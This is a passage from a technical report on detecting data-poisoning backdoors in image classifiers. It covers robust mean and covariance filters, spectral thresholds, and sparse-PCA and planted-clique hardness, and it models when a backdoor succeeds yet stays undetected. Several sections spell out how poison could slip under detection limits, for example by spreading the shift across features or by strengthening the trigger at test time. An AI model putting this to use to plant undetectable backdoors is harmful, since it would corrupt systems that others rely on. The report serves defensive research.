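Diakonikolas and Kane note that simple generalizations of the median, such as the median of each coordinate, can have errors of the same order, ε√d. Tukey's median, which uses the medians along all directions, avoids errors this large but is NP-hard to compute in general. *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for a multivariate trimmed mean, which has the best possible error rate but no known polynomial-time implementation.

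Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, found a fast filter whose error does not grow with d. Diakonikolas, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, reduced the amount of data it needs and extended it to clean data about which the defender knows only that the variance is at most σ² in every direction. In that case it works as follows:

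1. Compute the mean and covariance matrix of the current examples.
2. If the top eigenvalue is at most 9σ², stop and return the mean.
3. Otherwise, subtract the mean from each example and project the result onto the top eigenvector.
4. Draw a random cutoff between zero and the largest absolute projection, with high values more likely, and remove the examples beyond it.
5. Go back to step 1.

The random cutoff limits how much clean data is lost. If the probability that the cutoff falls below x is proportional to x², the filter removes each example with probability proportional to its squared projection. When the top eigenvalue exceeds 9σ², the poisoned examples account for most of the total squared projection, because the clean ones have a variance of at most σ². Each round therefore removes more poisoned than clean examples on average, and the whole procedure removes only on the order of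 εn examples. Other versions lower the weights of suspicious examples instead of removing them.

The top-direction filter of Tran and colleagues keeps the projection step but drops the stopping rule and the repetition.

### Why a small top eigenvalue protects the mean

Suppose the filter has stopped with top eigenvalue λ. Let ε now be the poisoned share of the remaining examples, and let m_c and m_p be the means of the remaining clean and poisoned examples. The formula for the covariance of a mixture applies to any two groups, so the variance along the line between the two means is at least ε(1−ε)‖m_p − m_c‖². It cannot exceed λ, which gives

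‖m_p − m_c‖² ≤ λ / (ε(1−ε)).

The overall mean lies at distance ε‖m_p − m_c‖ from the clean mean m_c. This distance is therefore at most √(ελ/(1−ε)), or about 3σ√ε when λ is 9σ² and ε is small.

This inequality holds for any poison and any sample size. A second error comes from clean examples that the attacker or the filter has removed. If these make up a fraction ε of the clean data, their mean is at most about σ/√ε from the clean mean, since otherwise the clean variance would exceed σ². Removing them therefore moves the mean by at most about σ√ε. Both errors match the unavoidable error up to a constant factor.

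Diakonikolas and Kane prove a sharper version for clean data with variance close to 1 in every direction. The bound then depends on λ only through its excess over 1, and if the data also have light tails, the error falls to order ε√log(1/ε).

In the deer class with 250 poisoned images, an eigenvalue of 9σ² means the poison has moved the mean by at most 0.67σ. By comparison, the average of 5,000 clean images has a sampling error of about 0.9σ in 4,096 dimensions.

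### When a single cut finds the poisoned examples

Identifying the poisoned examples is harder than protecting the mean. To identify them with a single projection, Tran and colleagues require the condition given earlier, ‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε, where σ² bounds the variance of both the clean and the poisoned examples in every direction.

Let v be the top eigenvector of the true covariance matrix. The lemma states that there is a cutoff t such that the absolute projection on v is above t for at most a fraction ε of the clean examples and below t for at most a fraction ε of the poisoned ones.

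The proof first shows that v points largely along Δ. The variance along Δ is at least ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖², and the variance along v is at least as large. Let D = |vᵀΔ| be the distance between the group means along v. The scatter within the groups contributes at most σ² to the variance along v, and the distance between the means contributes ε(1−ε)D². Hence

ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖² ≤ σ² + ε(1−ε)D², so D² ≥ ‖Δ‖² − σ²/(ε(1−ε)).

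Since ε is less than one half, the subtracted term is less than 2σ²/ε. ‖Δ‖² is at least 6σ²/ε, so D is at least 2σ/√ε.

By Chebyshev's inequality, at most a fraction ε of each group lies more than σ/√ε from its own mean along v. The clean mean is εD from the overall mean, so the cutoff t = εD + σ/√ε leaves at most a fraction ε of the clean examples outside. The poisoned mean is (1−ε)D from the overall mean, so a poisoned example can fall inside the cutoff only if it lies at least (1−2ε)D − σ/√ε from the poisoned mean. If this distance is at least σ/√ε, which means (1−2ε)D ≥ 2σ/√ε, at most a fraction ε of the poisoned examples fall inside.

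The published proof omits the factor 1 − 2ε. The argument still works for ε up to 5%, because D is then about 2.2σ/√ε. With 500 poisoned deer images, ε is 9.1%, and the argument works only if the constant 6 is increased to about 7.1.

### Comparison with the BBP threshold

The following table compares the conditions for 250 poisoned images in the deer class.

| Result | Shift needed | Main assumptions |
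|---|---|---|
| An eigenvalue leaves the bulk | 4.4σ | Random noise, equal variances |
| The filter removes over 99% of the poison | 6.6σ | Gaussian noise, equal variances |
| Lemma for the true covariance | 11.2σ | Variance at most σ² |
| Lemma for a finite sample | 14.5σ | Also bounded lengths, and n of order d·log(n)/ε |

The lemma requires the spike strength θ to be at least 6(1−ε), or 5.7 here, and the BBP condition requires it to exceed √γ, or 0.88. When ε is small, the minimum squared shift under each condition is proportional to 1/ε, so the ratio of the two shifts hardly depends on how many images the attacker poisons.

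The lemma needs a larger shift both because its goal is stricter and because it allows any distribution with the given variance. Some of the increase due to the second reason is unavoidable. Suppose 250 of the 5,000 clean deer photographs show snow and all have one representation, while the other 4,750 share another. The snow group can lie up to 4.4σ from the clean mean without the clean variance exceeding σ² (the match with the BBP figure is a coincidence). If an attacker gives the trucks the same representation as the snow group, no function of the representation can distinguish the two. When only the variance of the distribution is known, the minimum shift required therefore lies between 4.4σ and 11.2σ.

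With very few examples, the BBP condition is stricter than the lemma. The lemma's requirement stays at 5.7 at any sample size, while √γ exceeds 5.7 once there are more than about 33 features per example. In a class of 100 examples with 4,096 features, poison could meet the lemma's requirement and still produce no outlier in the sample eigenvalues. The finite-sample version rules this out by requiring more data.

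The lemma does not explain why the filter works on real images. Tran and colleagues found that planes labeled "bird" moved the class mean by 6.2 and that this backdoor needed 500 poisoned images. With that number, Δ is about 68 units long. The largest singular value of the clean birds, 1,194, corresponds to a standard deviation of about 17 along the widest direction, which is the lemma's σ. The lemma then requires Δ to be at least 137 units long, twice its actual length. Yet in their main experiments with 500 poisoned images, the filter missed at most seven.

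The filter probably works because the birds vary less along Δ than along their widest direction. The top eigenvalue with the planes included was about 473, and the distance between the means contributes 384 to the variance along Δ. The variance within the groups along Δ is therefore at most about 90, compared with 285 along the widest clean direction, so the shift is at least seven within-group standard deviations.

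### Robust estimates of the covariance

A worst-case guarantee for the robust covariance estimate used in whitening requires far more data than one for the mean. The filter for the mean searches for a direction in which the data have too much variance. The filter for the covariance works similarly, but it searches for a quadratic function of the features whose variance, computed from fourth moments, is too large.

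For Gaussian data with mean zero, Diakonikolas, Li and colleagues prove that on the order of d²/ε² examples, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to find an estimate Σ̂ with

‖Σ^(−1/2) Σ̂ Σ^(−1/2) − I‖_F of order ε·log(1/ε),

where Σ is the clean covariance and the subscript F stands for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For the deer class, d²/ε² is about 7.4 billion. Ignoring constants and logarithms, 5,250 examples would be enough for three features.

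In their simulations, the filter worked with much less data. With 5% contamination and 100 features, d²/ε² is 4 million, but with 20,000 examples the filter's error exceeded that of the clean sample covariance by only about 0.0001. However, the simulated poison followed a few fixed patterns, and a real attacker could use others. Limited memory also prevented tests with more than 100 features.

The Frobenius norm is a strict measure of error that requires about d² examples even without poison. A defender who only wants the variance in every direction to within a factor of two needs on the order of d examples, but the known methods that use so few take exponential time. *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart, 2016) gives evidence that no fast method can do much better than d². It studies statistical-query algorithms,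 which request averages of chosen functions to a limited precision instead of looking at individual examples. This class includes most spectral and moment methods. To estimate the covariance, such an algorithm needs either exponentially many queries or a precision that requires nearly d² examples, even in Huber's model. *Sum-of-squares lower bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (2024) proves a related limit for a powerful family of convex-optimization methods.

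A small poisoned share makes the problem easier. *SoS Certificates for Sparse Singular Values and Their Applications* (Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues, 2024) shows how to estimate the covariance of Gaussian data to within 10% in every direction from roughly ε²d² + d examples. That is about 42,000 examples for the deer class, or 5,250 if the defender uses 1,300 features. The running time is polynomial, but its exponent grows as the sample size approaches this limit, so the method is unlikely to be practical for network features.

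Lower bounds based on low-degree polynomials nearly match this sample size. However, Jia and Vijayaraghavan (2026), in *Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery*, found a problem that such bounds wrongly predict to be hard.

M-estimators, an older approach to robust covariance, give less weight to examples that are long relative to the estimated covariance. Morales-Jimenez, Couillet and McKay (2015), in *Large Dimensional Analysis of Robust M-Estimators of Covariance with Outliers*, used random matrix theory to analyze how such estimators treat arbitrary outliers when n and d are both large. All clean examples receive the same weight in the limit. An outlier's weight depends mostly on how it aligns with the inverse of the clean covariance. Huber's version suppresses outliers best, while estimators closer to Tyler's can amplify some of them. *Large-dimensional behavior of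 regularized Maronna's M-estimators of covariance matrices* (2018) directly measures how far outliers distort the final estimate, which the weights do not show.

These estimators would probably do little against a backdoor. A shift of 5σ hardly changes the length of an example in 4,096 dimensions, so poisoned and clean images would get almost the same weight.

### Keeping the training data secret

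An attacker who cannot see the clean data has to choose the poison in advance. Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*, suggest that secrecy could be a partial defence against poisoning if such an "oblivious" attacker is weaker than an "adaptive" one who sees the data. They consider Gaussian data with variance 1 in every direction and count the examples needed to distinguish a mean of zero from a mean of length at least α. Against an adaptive attacker, the number is of order

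max(√d/α², dε²/α⁴),

up to logarithmic factors. Against an oblivious attacker, the second term shrinks to dε³/α⁴ when d is very large. With 1% poison, the defender would then need about a hundredth of the data.

However, the test that achieves this saving is not computationally efficient. For fast tests, Canonne and colleagues give evidence that the defender needs as much data against an oblivious attacker as against an adaptive one. If the goal is to estimate the mean rather than test it, secrecy does not reduce the order of the sample size, even for slow algorithms.

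Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, show that secrecy has limited benefit in general. If an algorithm works against an oblivious attacker, the defender can make it work against an adaptive one by collecting a larger sample and running the algorithm on a random subset. Its size only has to be polynomial in n, but their bound on the larger sample grows like n⁴. For n = 5,250 this is nearly 10¹⁵ images, so a defender with a realistic amount of data may still benefit from secrecy.

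### From a protected mean to a protected network

A network learns from individual examples, so a backdoor can survive even if the poison hardly moves the mean or covariance. In the equal-variance model, 250 poisoned deer images with a shift of 12σ give a top sample eigenvalue of 8.4σ². This is below the theoretical stopping value of 9σ², so the filter of Diakonikolas, Li and colleagues would return the mean without removing any images, whereas the top-direction filter would remove nearly all of the poison. Stopping there is correct for a mean estimator, because the poison has moved the mean by less than 0.6σ.

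The filter would also leave all 500 planes labeled "bird" in the training set. They raised the top eigenvalue to only 1.7 times its clean value, so with σ² set to the largest clean variance, the filter would stop immediately.

Diakonikolas and Kane explain that a mean estimator only has to deal with "consequential outliers", those that can move the estimate substantially. Outliers in random directions largely cancel out, and it may be impossible to tell them from clean data. But a backdoor depends on poisoned examples that teach the network to associate the trigger with the attacker's label, and these examples need not move the mean much. Tran and colleagues tried robust training methods from the same theory, which were designed for attacks on overall accuracy. These methods could not reliably detect the backdoor examples.

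Robust filters can also remove clean points from small groups. Diakonikolas, Li and colleagues added artificial noise to genetic data from 1,387 Europeans. The top two principal components of this data normally resemble a map of Europe. Their covariance filter removed most of the noise and recovered the map, but it also removed some real people from Eastern Europe and from Turkey, which had only four people in the dataset.

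Tran and colleagues' lemma implies that at most 12 of 250 poisoned images would survive its cutoff if the shift were 11.2σ or more. We cannot determine from robust statistics whether so few images could still plant a backdoor, or whether an attack can succeed with a much smaller shift.

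## Computational limits: detection that is possible in principle but not known to be fast

When the clean variances are equal, the direction of the shift Δ does not affect how well principal component analysis detects it. A defender who suspects that Δ is sparse, with only s nonzero coordinates out of d, can in principle detect much shorter shifts than this method can. But the method that detects the shortest shifts tries every possible set of s features, which takes far too long, and no known fast method does as well.

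### Looking for a shift in a few features

Suppose the clean features have variance 1 in every direction and the poison adds a spike of strength θ, spread evenly over s features.

A coordinate-wise method compares the sample variances of single features. The spike adds θ/s to the variance of each of the s affected features. The sample variance of a clean feature has an error of order 1/√n, and the largest of d such errors is of order √(log d/n). The affected features therefore stand out if θ exceeds about s√(log d/n).

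Exhaustive search computes the top eigenvalue of the covariance matrix for every set of s features. For the right set, the spike adds the full θ to this eigenvalue. There are fewer than dˢ sets, and the largest error among them is of order √(s log d/n), so θ only has to exceed an amount of that order. The BBP threshold for principal component analysis on all the features is larger, at √(d/n), and does not depend on s.

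The table gives these rates for 5,000 examples with 4,096 features each, with all constants set to one. The figures in brackets are the corresponding shifts if 250 of the examples are poisoned.

| Method | Spike strength needed | s = 9 | s = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | √(s log d/n) | 0.12 (1.6σ) | 0.32 (2.6σ) |
| Coordinate-wise | s√(log d/n) | 0.37 (2.8σ) | 2.45 (7.2σ) |
| Principal component analysis | √(d/n) | 0.91 (4.4σ) | 0.91 (4.4σ) |

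A fast coordinate-wise method beats principal component analysis when the shift affects nine features but does worse when it affects 60, and the two break even at about 22. With nine or 60 features, exhaustive search could detect a spike about a third as strong as the weakest one the better fast method can detect, but it would have to try about 9 × 10²⁶ sets of nine features or about 10¹³⁵ sets of 60. The gap between exhaustive search and the fast methods is widest at the break-even point, where the fast methods need a spike 4.7 times as strong, or equivalently a shift 2.2 times as long.

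Sparsity never makes a shift harder to detect here, because principal component analysis still finds any shift longer than 4.4σ. An attacker who could choose would prefer to spread the shift over many features.

Berthet and Rigollet (2013), in *Computational Lower Bounds for Sparse PCA*, prove that no test, however slow, can improve on the rate of exhaustive search when s is somewhat below √d. Their own fast test uses a semidefinite program, an optimization over matrices that can be solved in polynomial time. Searching for the sparse direction v with the largest variance is the same as searching for the matrix vvᵀ. The program instead searches the larger set of matrices with nonnegative eigenvalues, diagonal entries that sum to 1, and entries whose absolute values sum to at most s. The extra matrices make the maximum easy to find but raise it on clean data, so the test needs a spike of order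 s√(log d/n), the same rate as the coordinate-wise method.

The table is for comparing the methods, and the actual thresholds may be higher. Berthet and Rigollet's guarantees multiply the rate by a constant of 15 for exhaustive search and 23 for the semidefinite program. With nine affected features out of 4,096 and an error rate of 5%, the guarantee for exhaustive search requires at least about 29,000 examples, and the one for the semidefinite program requires at least about 900,000.

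More precise constants are known for a related model, a symmetric matrix of Gaussian noise plus a sparse rank-one signal. Banks and Moore prove that exhaustive methods can detect signals below the spectral threshold if at most 5.4% of the coordinates are nonzero. If 60 of 4,096 coordinates are nonzero, the required signal is at most 59% of the spectral threshold by their formula. If at least 60% of the coordinates are nonzero, no method can detect signals below the threshold. Dumitriu, Flynn and Wang (2026) report in *BBP Phase Transition for a Doubly Sparse Deformed Model* that many researchers conjecture the symmetric and covariance models are equally hard computationally.

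### Is the shift of a small trigger sparse?

A one-pixel trigger is extremely sparse in the image, changing three of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 photograph, one for each colour. But spectral defences work on the network's representations, where the shift caused by the trigger need not be sparse. Each convolutional layer combines neighbouring positions, so a single pixel affects a growing area, and each output of a fully connected layer then combines all of that layer's inputs.

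Training could still concentrate the trigger's effect in a few features. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) mentions that some defences prune neurons with unusual activation patterns, which makes most sense if a backdoor acts through relatively few neurons. A defender could check for this concentration by planting a known trigger in a test model and measuring what share of ‖Δ‖² lies in the largest coordinates. That share might differ across layers and triggers.

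Even a sparse shift can be hard to detect when the clean features have unequal variances. At the detection limit of the coordinate-wise method, the poison raises the variance of each affected feature by only about 4%, far less than the clean variances of real features differ from one another. Full whitening would remove these differences, but it also mixes the features and can turn a sparse shift into a dense one. Dividing each feature by its own clean standard deviation preserves sparsity but leaves the features correlated.

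### From planted cliques to sparse spikes

Finding the sparse direction of greatest variance is NP-hard for arbitrary matrices. But a defender works with the covariance matrix of mostly random data, for which the problem could be much easier, so NP-hardness does not explain the gap. Berthet and Rigollet therefore start from a problem that seems to be hard even on random inputs.

In the planted clique problem, each pair of a graph's N vertices is joined with probability 1/2. Someone may then have chosen k vertices and joined all of them to one another, forming a clique. The task is to decide whether this happened. Cliques that arise by chance have at most about 2 log₂ N vertices, so exhaustive search can detect anything larger. All known polynomial-time methods need a clique of order √N. With a million vertices, 2 log₂ N is about 40 and √N is 1,000.

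The limit for spectral methods is an eigenvalue threshold like the one for poisoned data. The graph's matrix has 1 for each joined pair of vertices and −1 for every other pair. Its noise eigenvalues reach up to 2√N, and the clique adds a rank-one matrix with eigenvalue k. The top eigenvalue rises above the noise eigenvalues once k exceeds √N.

In simplified form, the reduction from planted clique to sparse spikes divides the vertices into two halves. Each vertex in the first half becomes an example and each vertex in the second half becomes a feature, with the value 1 if the two are joined and −1 if they are not. Multiplying each example by a random sign keeps the mean at zero. Without a clique, the entries are coin flips and the variance is 1 in every direction. With a clique, apart from the random signs, about k/2 of the examples agree on the same k/2 features, like a small poisoned group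 with a sparse shift.

Let n = N/2 be the number of examples and s = k/2 the number of affected features. The group is a fraction s/n of the examples, and its shift has squared length s, so it adds a spike of strength about s²/n. Fast methods need a spike of order s/√n, ignoring the logarithm. These two strengths are equal when s = √n, which corresponds to a clique of order √N. A fast test for much weaker spikes would therefore detect cliques much smaller than √N, which no known polynomial-time algorithm can do.

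An earlier paper, *Optimal detection of sparse principal components in high dimension* (2012), had used planted clique only to show that particular fast tests are hard to improve. The 2013 argument covers every polynomial-time test that must work for a broad family of distributions. As *Optimal Average-Case Reductions to Sparse PCA* (2019) points out, the 2013 reduction produces data with entries of −1 and 1, so it does not prove hardness for Gaussian data with a spiked covariance matrix. It does not rule out a fast test that exploits some special property of Gaussian noise. Later reductions from planted clique also cover Gaussian data.

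Estimating the sparse direction seems to be hard too. Wang, Berthet and Samworth (2014), in *Statistical and computational trade-offs in estimation of sparse principal components*, show that if finding all the vertices of a planted clique is hard, no randomized polynomial-time method reaches the best possible accuracy. This assumption is essentially equivalent to the seemingly stronger one that detecting the clique is hard. Ghosal, Hair and colleagues (2026), in *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography*, cite a recent proof that a fast method for detecting the clique would also give a fast method for finding it.

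### Ruling out families of algorithms

Other evidence rules out families of algorithms, such as the sum-of-squares hierarchy, a sequence of ever larger semidefinite programs. The program at level ℓ takes time of order N to a power proportional to ℓ. According to *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (Kunisky and Mao, 2026), the best results show that level ℓ cannot find cliques smaller than N^(1/2 − c√(ℓ/log N)) for some constant c. This bound is slightly below √N, so a narrow range of clique sizes remains open. Dumitriu and colleagues cite similar lower bounds for sparse principal component analysis.

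The low-degree method considers all tests that compute a polynomial f of the data with degree at most D. It measures the best of them by the advantage

max over f of (E_poisoned[f] − E_clean[f]) / √Var_clean[f],

the difference in average value in units of the standard deviation on clean data. If the advantage stays bounded as the data grow, no polynomial of that degree reliably separates the two cases by its mean and variance. Researchers often take failure at a degree somewhat above log n as a sign that no polynomial-time algorithm succeeds. Polynomials of degree about log n are already quite powerful, since they can approximate the top eigenvalue of many random matrices. For sparse spikes, the low-degree method predicts the same gap as the reduction from planted clique.

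A problem isn't necessarily computationally hard because one family of algorithms fails or the search landscape is unfavourable. Maleki and colleagues give an example with four-dimensional arrays of side p, where statistical-query algorithms need at least p³ samples to find a rank-one signal but a spectral method needs only about p². They also describe a barrier that traps local search methods in the planted clique problem, even for some cliques large enough to find easily. Changing the function that the search optimizes removes this barrier.

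### Trading computing time for sensitivity

*Subexponential-time algorithms for sparse PCA* (Ding, Kunisky, Wein and Bandeira, 2024) presents algorithms for this gap that are slower than the fast methods but faster than a full exhaustive search. They search exhaustively for a small number ℓ of the affected features, then use those to identify the rest.

For a set of ℓ affected features, the spike adds θℓ/s to the variance in the right direction, while the largest error over all sets of this size is of order √(ℓ log d/n). The spike must therefore exceed about

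s√(log d/(ℓn)).

This is the coordinate-wise rate when ℓ = 1 and the exhaustive-search rate when ℓ = s. In the example with nine affected features, setting ℓ = 3 lowers the required spike strength from 0.37 to 0.21 and requires checking 11 billion triples of features, which is feasible. With 60 affected features, the defender would have to search sets of eight features before the method beat principal component analysis, and there are about 2 × 10²⁴ such sets.

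If the spike is a fixed fraction of the BBP threshold, the running time is roughly exp(s²/d), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, compared with exp(s) for exhaustive search. Low-degree bounds suggest that this trade-off is close to the best possible. Li (2026), in *Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II*, reaches the same conclusion for the related problem of finding a small block with a raised average in a large noisy matrix, where the running time of the best known algorithms matches the low-degree prediction.

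### Planted clique after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

As of late 2026, nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for cliques much smaller than √N, but newer algorithms have lowered the constant multiplying √N. The best nearly linear-time algorithm in the literature needed a clique of about 0.61√N vertices. Kunisky and Mao's algorithm needs 0.33√N and runs in time of order N^2.37. For a graph with a million vertices, this lowers the smallest detectable clique from about 607 vertices to 332. More computing time lowers the constant further, but the clique size remains a fixed multiple of √N. Ghosal and colleagues are confident enough in the problem's hardness to base a public-key encryption scheme on it, together with a second assumption about noisy linear equations.

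In October 2026, an AI system from OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a much more prominent assumption. The hypothesis states that 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula of a certain form can be true, takes exponential time in the number n of variables. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow explains that the new algorithm runs in about 2^(n·log log n/√log n) time, which is less than exponential but far more than polynomial.

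The refutation does not settle how hard sparse detection is. The hypothesis concerned the hardest formulas of each size, whereas planted clique and sparse spikes concern random inputs, and the evidence for their hardness does not rest on the hypothesis. The running times also differ. Exhaustive search over sets of about 2 log₂ N vertices already detects a planted clique in time of order N to the power log N, far below exponential time, and the open question is whether polynomial time is enough. Fortnow also notes that the algorithm does not speed up NP problems in general, because translating them into 3-SAT can add too many variables. The refutation is still a reason for some caution, since many experts had relied on the hypothesis for decades.

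### Counterexamples to the low-degree conjecture

The low-degree method has had more direct setbacks. A 2018 conjecture stated that a bounded advantage would rule out fast algorithms if the clean data consisted of independent random bits, relabeling the vertices left the planted distribution unchanged, and the algorithm had to tolerate some random noise.

Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, constructed random graphs that meet these conditions. Polynomials of degree nearly n have no advantage on them, but an algorithm based on error-correcting codes recognizes them in time n^(O(log n)). This left open the polynomial-time version of the conjecture, which Mao (2026) refuted in *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, using graphs that an algorithm can recognize in time proportional to the size of the input. The algorithm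 builds a matrix from products of the graph's entries and computes its rank.

Both constructions hide an algebraic structure that seems unlikely to arise in a network's features. Two other examples are closer to spectral detection. Buhai and colleagues also designed a pair of random matrix models that low-degree polynomials cannot distinguish, although the largest eigenvalue distinguishes them easily. The entries of the null matrix are not independent, so this example falls outside the original conjecture.

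The other example, from Jia and Vijayaraghavan, concerns robust subspace recovery, where a small share of the points lies in a low-dimensional subspace. In the simplest case, these points are all at zero, while the remaining points vary widely in length. The low-degree advantage stays small even for polynomials of very high degree, but a defender can detect the points at zero by looking for points that coincide or nearly coincide. The same check would expose 250 poisoned images with identical representations. An attacker who relied on a low-degree bound could therefore fail if the poison clustered too tightly.

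None of these examples gives a faster method for sparse spikes in Gaussian noise. Buhai and colleagues still accept a vanishing advantage as evidence of hardness, and Li continued to use the method after their counterexample. Mao suggests that a corrected conjecture should exclude algebraic structure that remains detectable after noise, but leaves open how to define that structure. For sparse spikes, the evidence from planted clique remains, so the gap is probably real, although nobody has proved it. The same hardness would also limit defenders who inspect a finished network instead of its training data, since Choudhary and colleagues prove that certain sparse changes to its weights can be as hard to detect as sparse spikes.

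### A small minority below the spectral threshold

A second gap can arise even if the shift is not sparse. The covariance matrix reflects the variance that the poison adds, but not that this variance comes from a small group on one side. In principle, a slower method could use this asymmetry to detect poison below the BBP threshold.

Caltagirone, Lelarge and Miolane (2016), in *Recovering asymmetric communities in the stochastic block model*, studied the effect in random graphs with two communities of different sizes. Two vertices are joined with a probability that depends on their communities, but every vertex has the same expected number of neighbours, so counting neighbours reveals nothing. Spectral methods work above the Kesten–Stigum threshold, the counterpart of the BBP threshold for such graphs. The smaller community's share p decides what is possible below it. If p is at least

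1/2 − 1/(2√3) ≈ 21%,

no method does better than guessing. If p is smaller, there is a range below the threshold that this impossibility result does not cover, and earlier work had shown that detection is possible in parts of it.

The 21% comes from an algorithm that repeatedly updates its guess for each vertex using the guesses for its neighbours. Let μ measure the accuracy of the guesses and let λ be the signal-to-noise ratio, scaled so that the threshold is at λ = 1. When μ is small, one update changes it to about

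λμ + (λ/2)(1 − 6p(1−p))μ².

Below the threshold, λ is less than 1, so guesses that are barely better than chance get worse. But the second term is positive when p is below 21%, and fairly accurate guesses can then improve. The algorithm cannot reach that accuracy from a random start, but it can if someone reveals the communities of enough vertices. A defender who has confirmed some poisoned examples by hand might have a similar advantage.

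For a minority of 5%, this range starts at λ ≈ 0.58. The results hold for graphs with a large average number of neighbours. Caltagirone and colleagues could verify some properties of the exact update rule only numerically. The claim that no fast method works in this range without revealed labels is a conjecture.

The evidence for symmetric matrices is stronger. *Rank-one matrix estimation* (Barbier, Dia and colleagues, 2018) proves an exact formula for the best possible accuracy when the data are a rank-one signal plus Gaussian noise. The theorem covers signals whose entries take two values with unequal probabilities, such as labels that mark each example as clean or poisoned. For some signals, the paper proves that estimation is possible in a range of noise levels where every known fast algorithm fails.

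The 21% result does not apply directly to a poisoned class, which is a Gaussian mixture. Banks and Moore prove that no method can detect two equally large groups below the BBP threshold. They also prove that slower methods can detect many equal groups below it, and with 5,000 examples and 4,096 features this proof applies to 28 or more groups. Neither result covers a mixture of one large group and one small one.

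A counting argument suggests that exhaustive search can detect some shifts that are too small for principal component analysis. Suppose 64 of 5,064 images are poisoned and the clean mean is known. The search would add up the representations in every possible set of 64 images, about 10¹⁴⁸ sets, and look for an unusually long sum. With Gaussian noise, the poisoned images would probably have a longer sum than any set of 64 from a clean class if the shift exceeds about 7.2σ. Principal component analysis needs 8.5σ. With 250 poisoned images, the same argument requires about 5σ, which is more than the 4.4σ that principal component analysis needs, so it does not show an advantage for exhaustive search there.

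The boundary for mixtures probably lies below 21%. The defender must estimate both the direction of the shift and which examples belong to which group, and errors in the direction make it harder to improve on good guesses. Expanding the accuracy equations of Zhong and colleagues in the same way as the update rule for graphs gives a boundary of about 14% for the deer class. The boundary approaches 21% only if there are many more features than examples. This calculation is heuristic, but a poisoned share of 5% is far enough below 14% that some detection below the BBP threshold is probably possible in principle.

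## Solvable models of the attack: can a backdoor work and stay undetected?

The BBP threshold is how far poisoned data must be shifted before spectral methods can detect it, but it doesn't determine whether a backdoor of that strength works. In linear regression, the backdoor's success rate also has a formula, so we can compare it directly with detectability.

### Regression on random data

Granziol and Flynn start with data whose labels are random, so there is nothing to learn. Each of the n examples has d independent Gaussian features of variance 1, and half of the examples are labeled +1 and half −1. The attacker takes some of the examples labeled −1, adds the same trigger αv to each, and changes their labels to +1. Here v is a unit vector, so α is the length of the trigger. Granziol and Flynn write θ for the poisoned share, but this report uses ε and keeps θ for the spike strength. Because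 the labels are random, the clean examples in both classes have the same distribution, and n, γ and ε can refer to the whole training set.

The learner fits a weight vector β and an intercept by least squares, usually with a ridge penalty on large weights. A new example x gets the score βᵀx plus the intercept, and the attack succeeds if the trigger makes this score positive. The poison adds only a rank-one matrix to the data, so random matrix theory gives the limiting distribution of the score.

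Without a penalty, the mean takes a few lines. The variance of the data along v is 1 + θ, with θ = ε(1−ε)α². The covariance between the coordinate along v and the label is ε(1−2ε)α. Least squares divides the covariance by the variance, and adding the intercept gives an example with the trigger the mean score

2ε + (1−2ε)·θ/(1+θ).

For small ε this is about θ/(1+θ). With unlimited data the other d − 1 weights would be zero, but with n examples they contain noise, which gives the score a variance of about γ/(1−γ). The success rate is therefore about

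Φ(θ/(1+θ) · √((1−γ)/γ)),

where Φ is the normal distribution function. The table evaluates this for γ = 0.013, the ratio for the 784 pixels and 60,000 training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. These are calculations for the idealized model with a very small poisoned share. In the last column the attacker uses a trigger twice as long at test time as in training.

| θ/√γ | Top eigenvalue | Overlap with Δ | Success | Success, trigger doubled |
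|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.24 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.24 | 0 | 68% | 83% |
| 1 | 1.24 | 0 | 81% | 96% |
| 1.5 | 1.26 | 0.52 | 90% | 99% |
| 2 | 1.30 | 0.71 | 95% | over 99% |
| 3 | 1.39 | 0.86 | 99% | over 99% |

The attack's success rate rises smoothly through the threshold, while the overlap stays at zero until the threshold and then climbs steeply. An attack exactly at the threshold succeeds 81% of the time, or 96% with the doubled trigger. For other values of γ, the success rate at the threshold is Φ(√((1−√γ)/(1+√γ))), which never exceeds 84% unless the attacker lengthens the trigger. A defender who inspects only the examples labeled +1 does slightly better, because there are half as many of them and the poisoned share is twice as large. An attack at this defender's threshold succeeds 74% of the time.

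Regression can learn from poisoned examples that principal component analysis cannot detect, because regression uses the labels. All the poisoned examples shift β in the same direction, whereas the defender has to search every direction for extra variance.

### When the classes really differ

The figure of 81% flatters the attacker. With random labels even a useless trigger "succeeds" half the time, and no real difference between the classes holds the prediction in place. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* extends the model to classes centred at μ and −μ, with any covariance matrix C. If C is the identity, there is no penalty and ε is small, its formulas give an example of class −1 with the trigger the mean score

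[(1 + 2m²)·εα²/(1 + εα²) − m²] / (1 + m²), where m = ‖μ‖.

The term −m² is the contribution of the true class. At m = 1.3 and the MNIST ratio, the model classifies 90% of clean examples correctly. With poison at the BBP threshold for the +1 class, it misclassifies only 15% of triggered examples, compared with 10% of clean ones. To raise this to half, the attacker needs a spike almost eight times as strong as the threshold. The attacker can instead keep the training trigger weak and use a stronger one at test time. At the threshold, the model misclassifies half the examples when the test trigger is about five times as long as the training trigger, and 95% when it is about twelve times as long.

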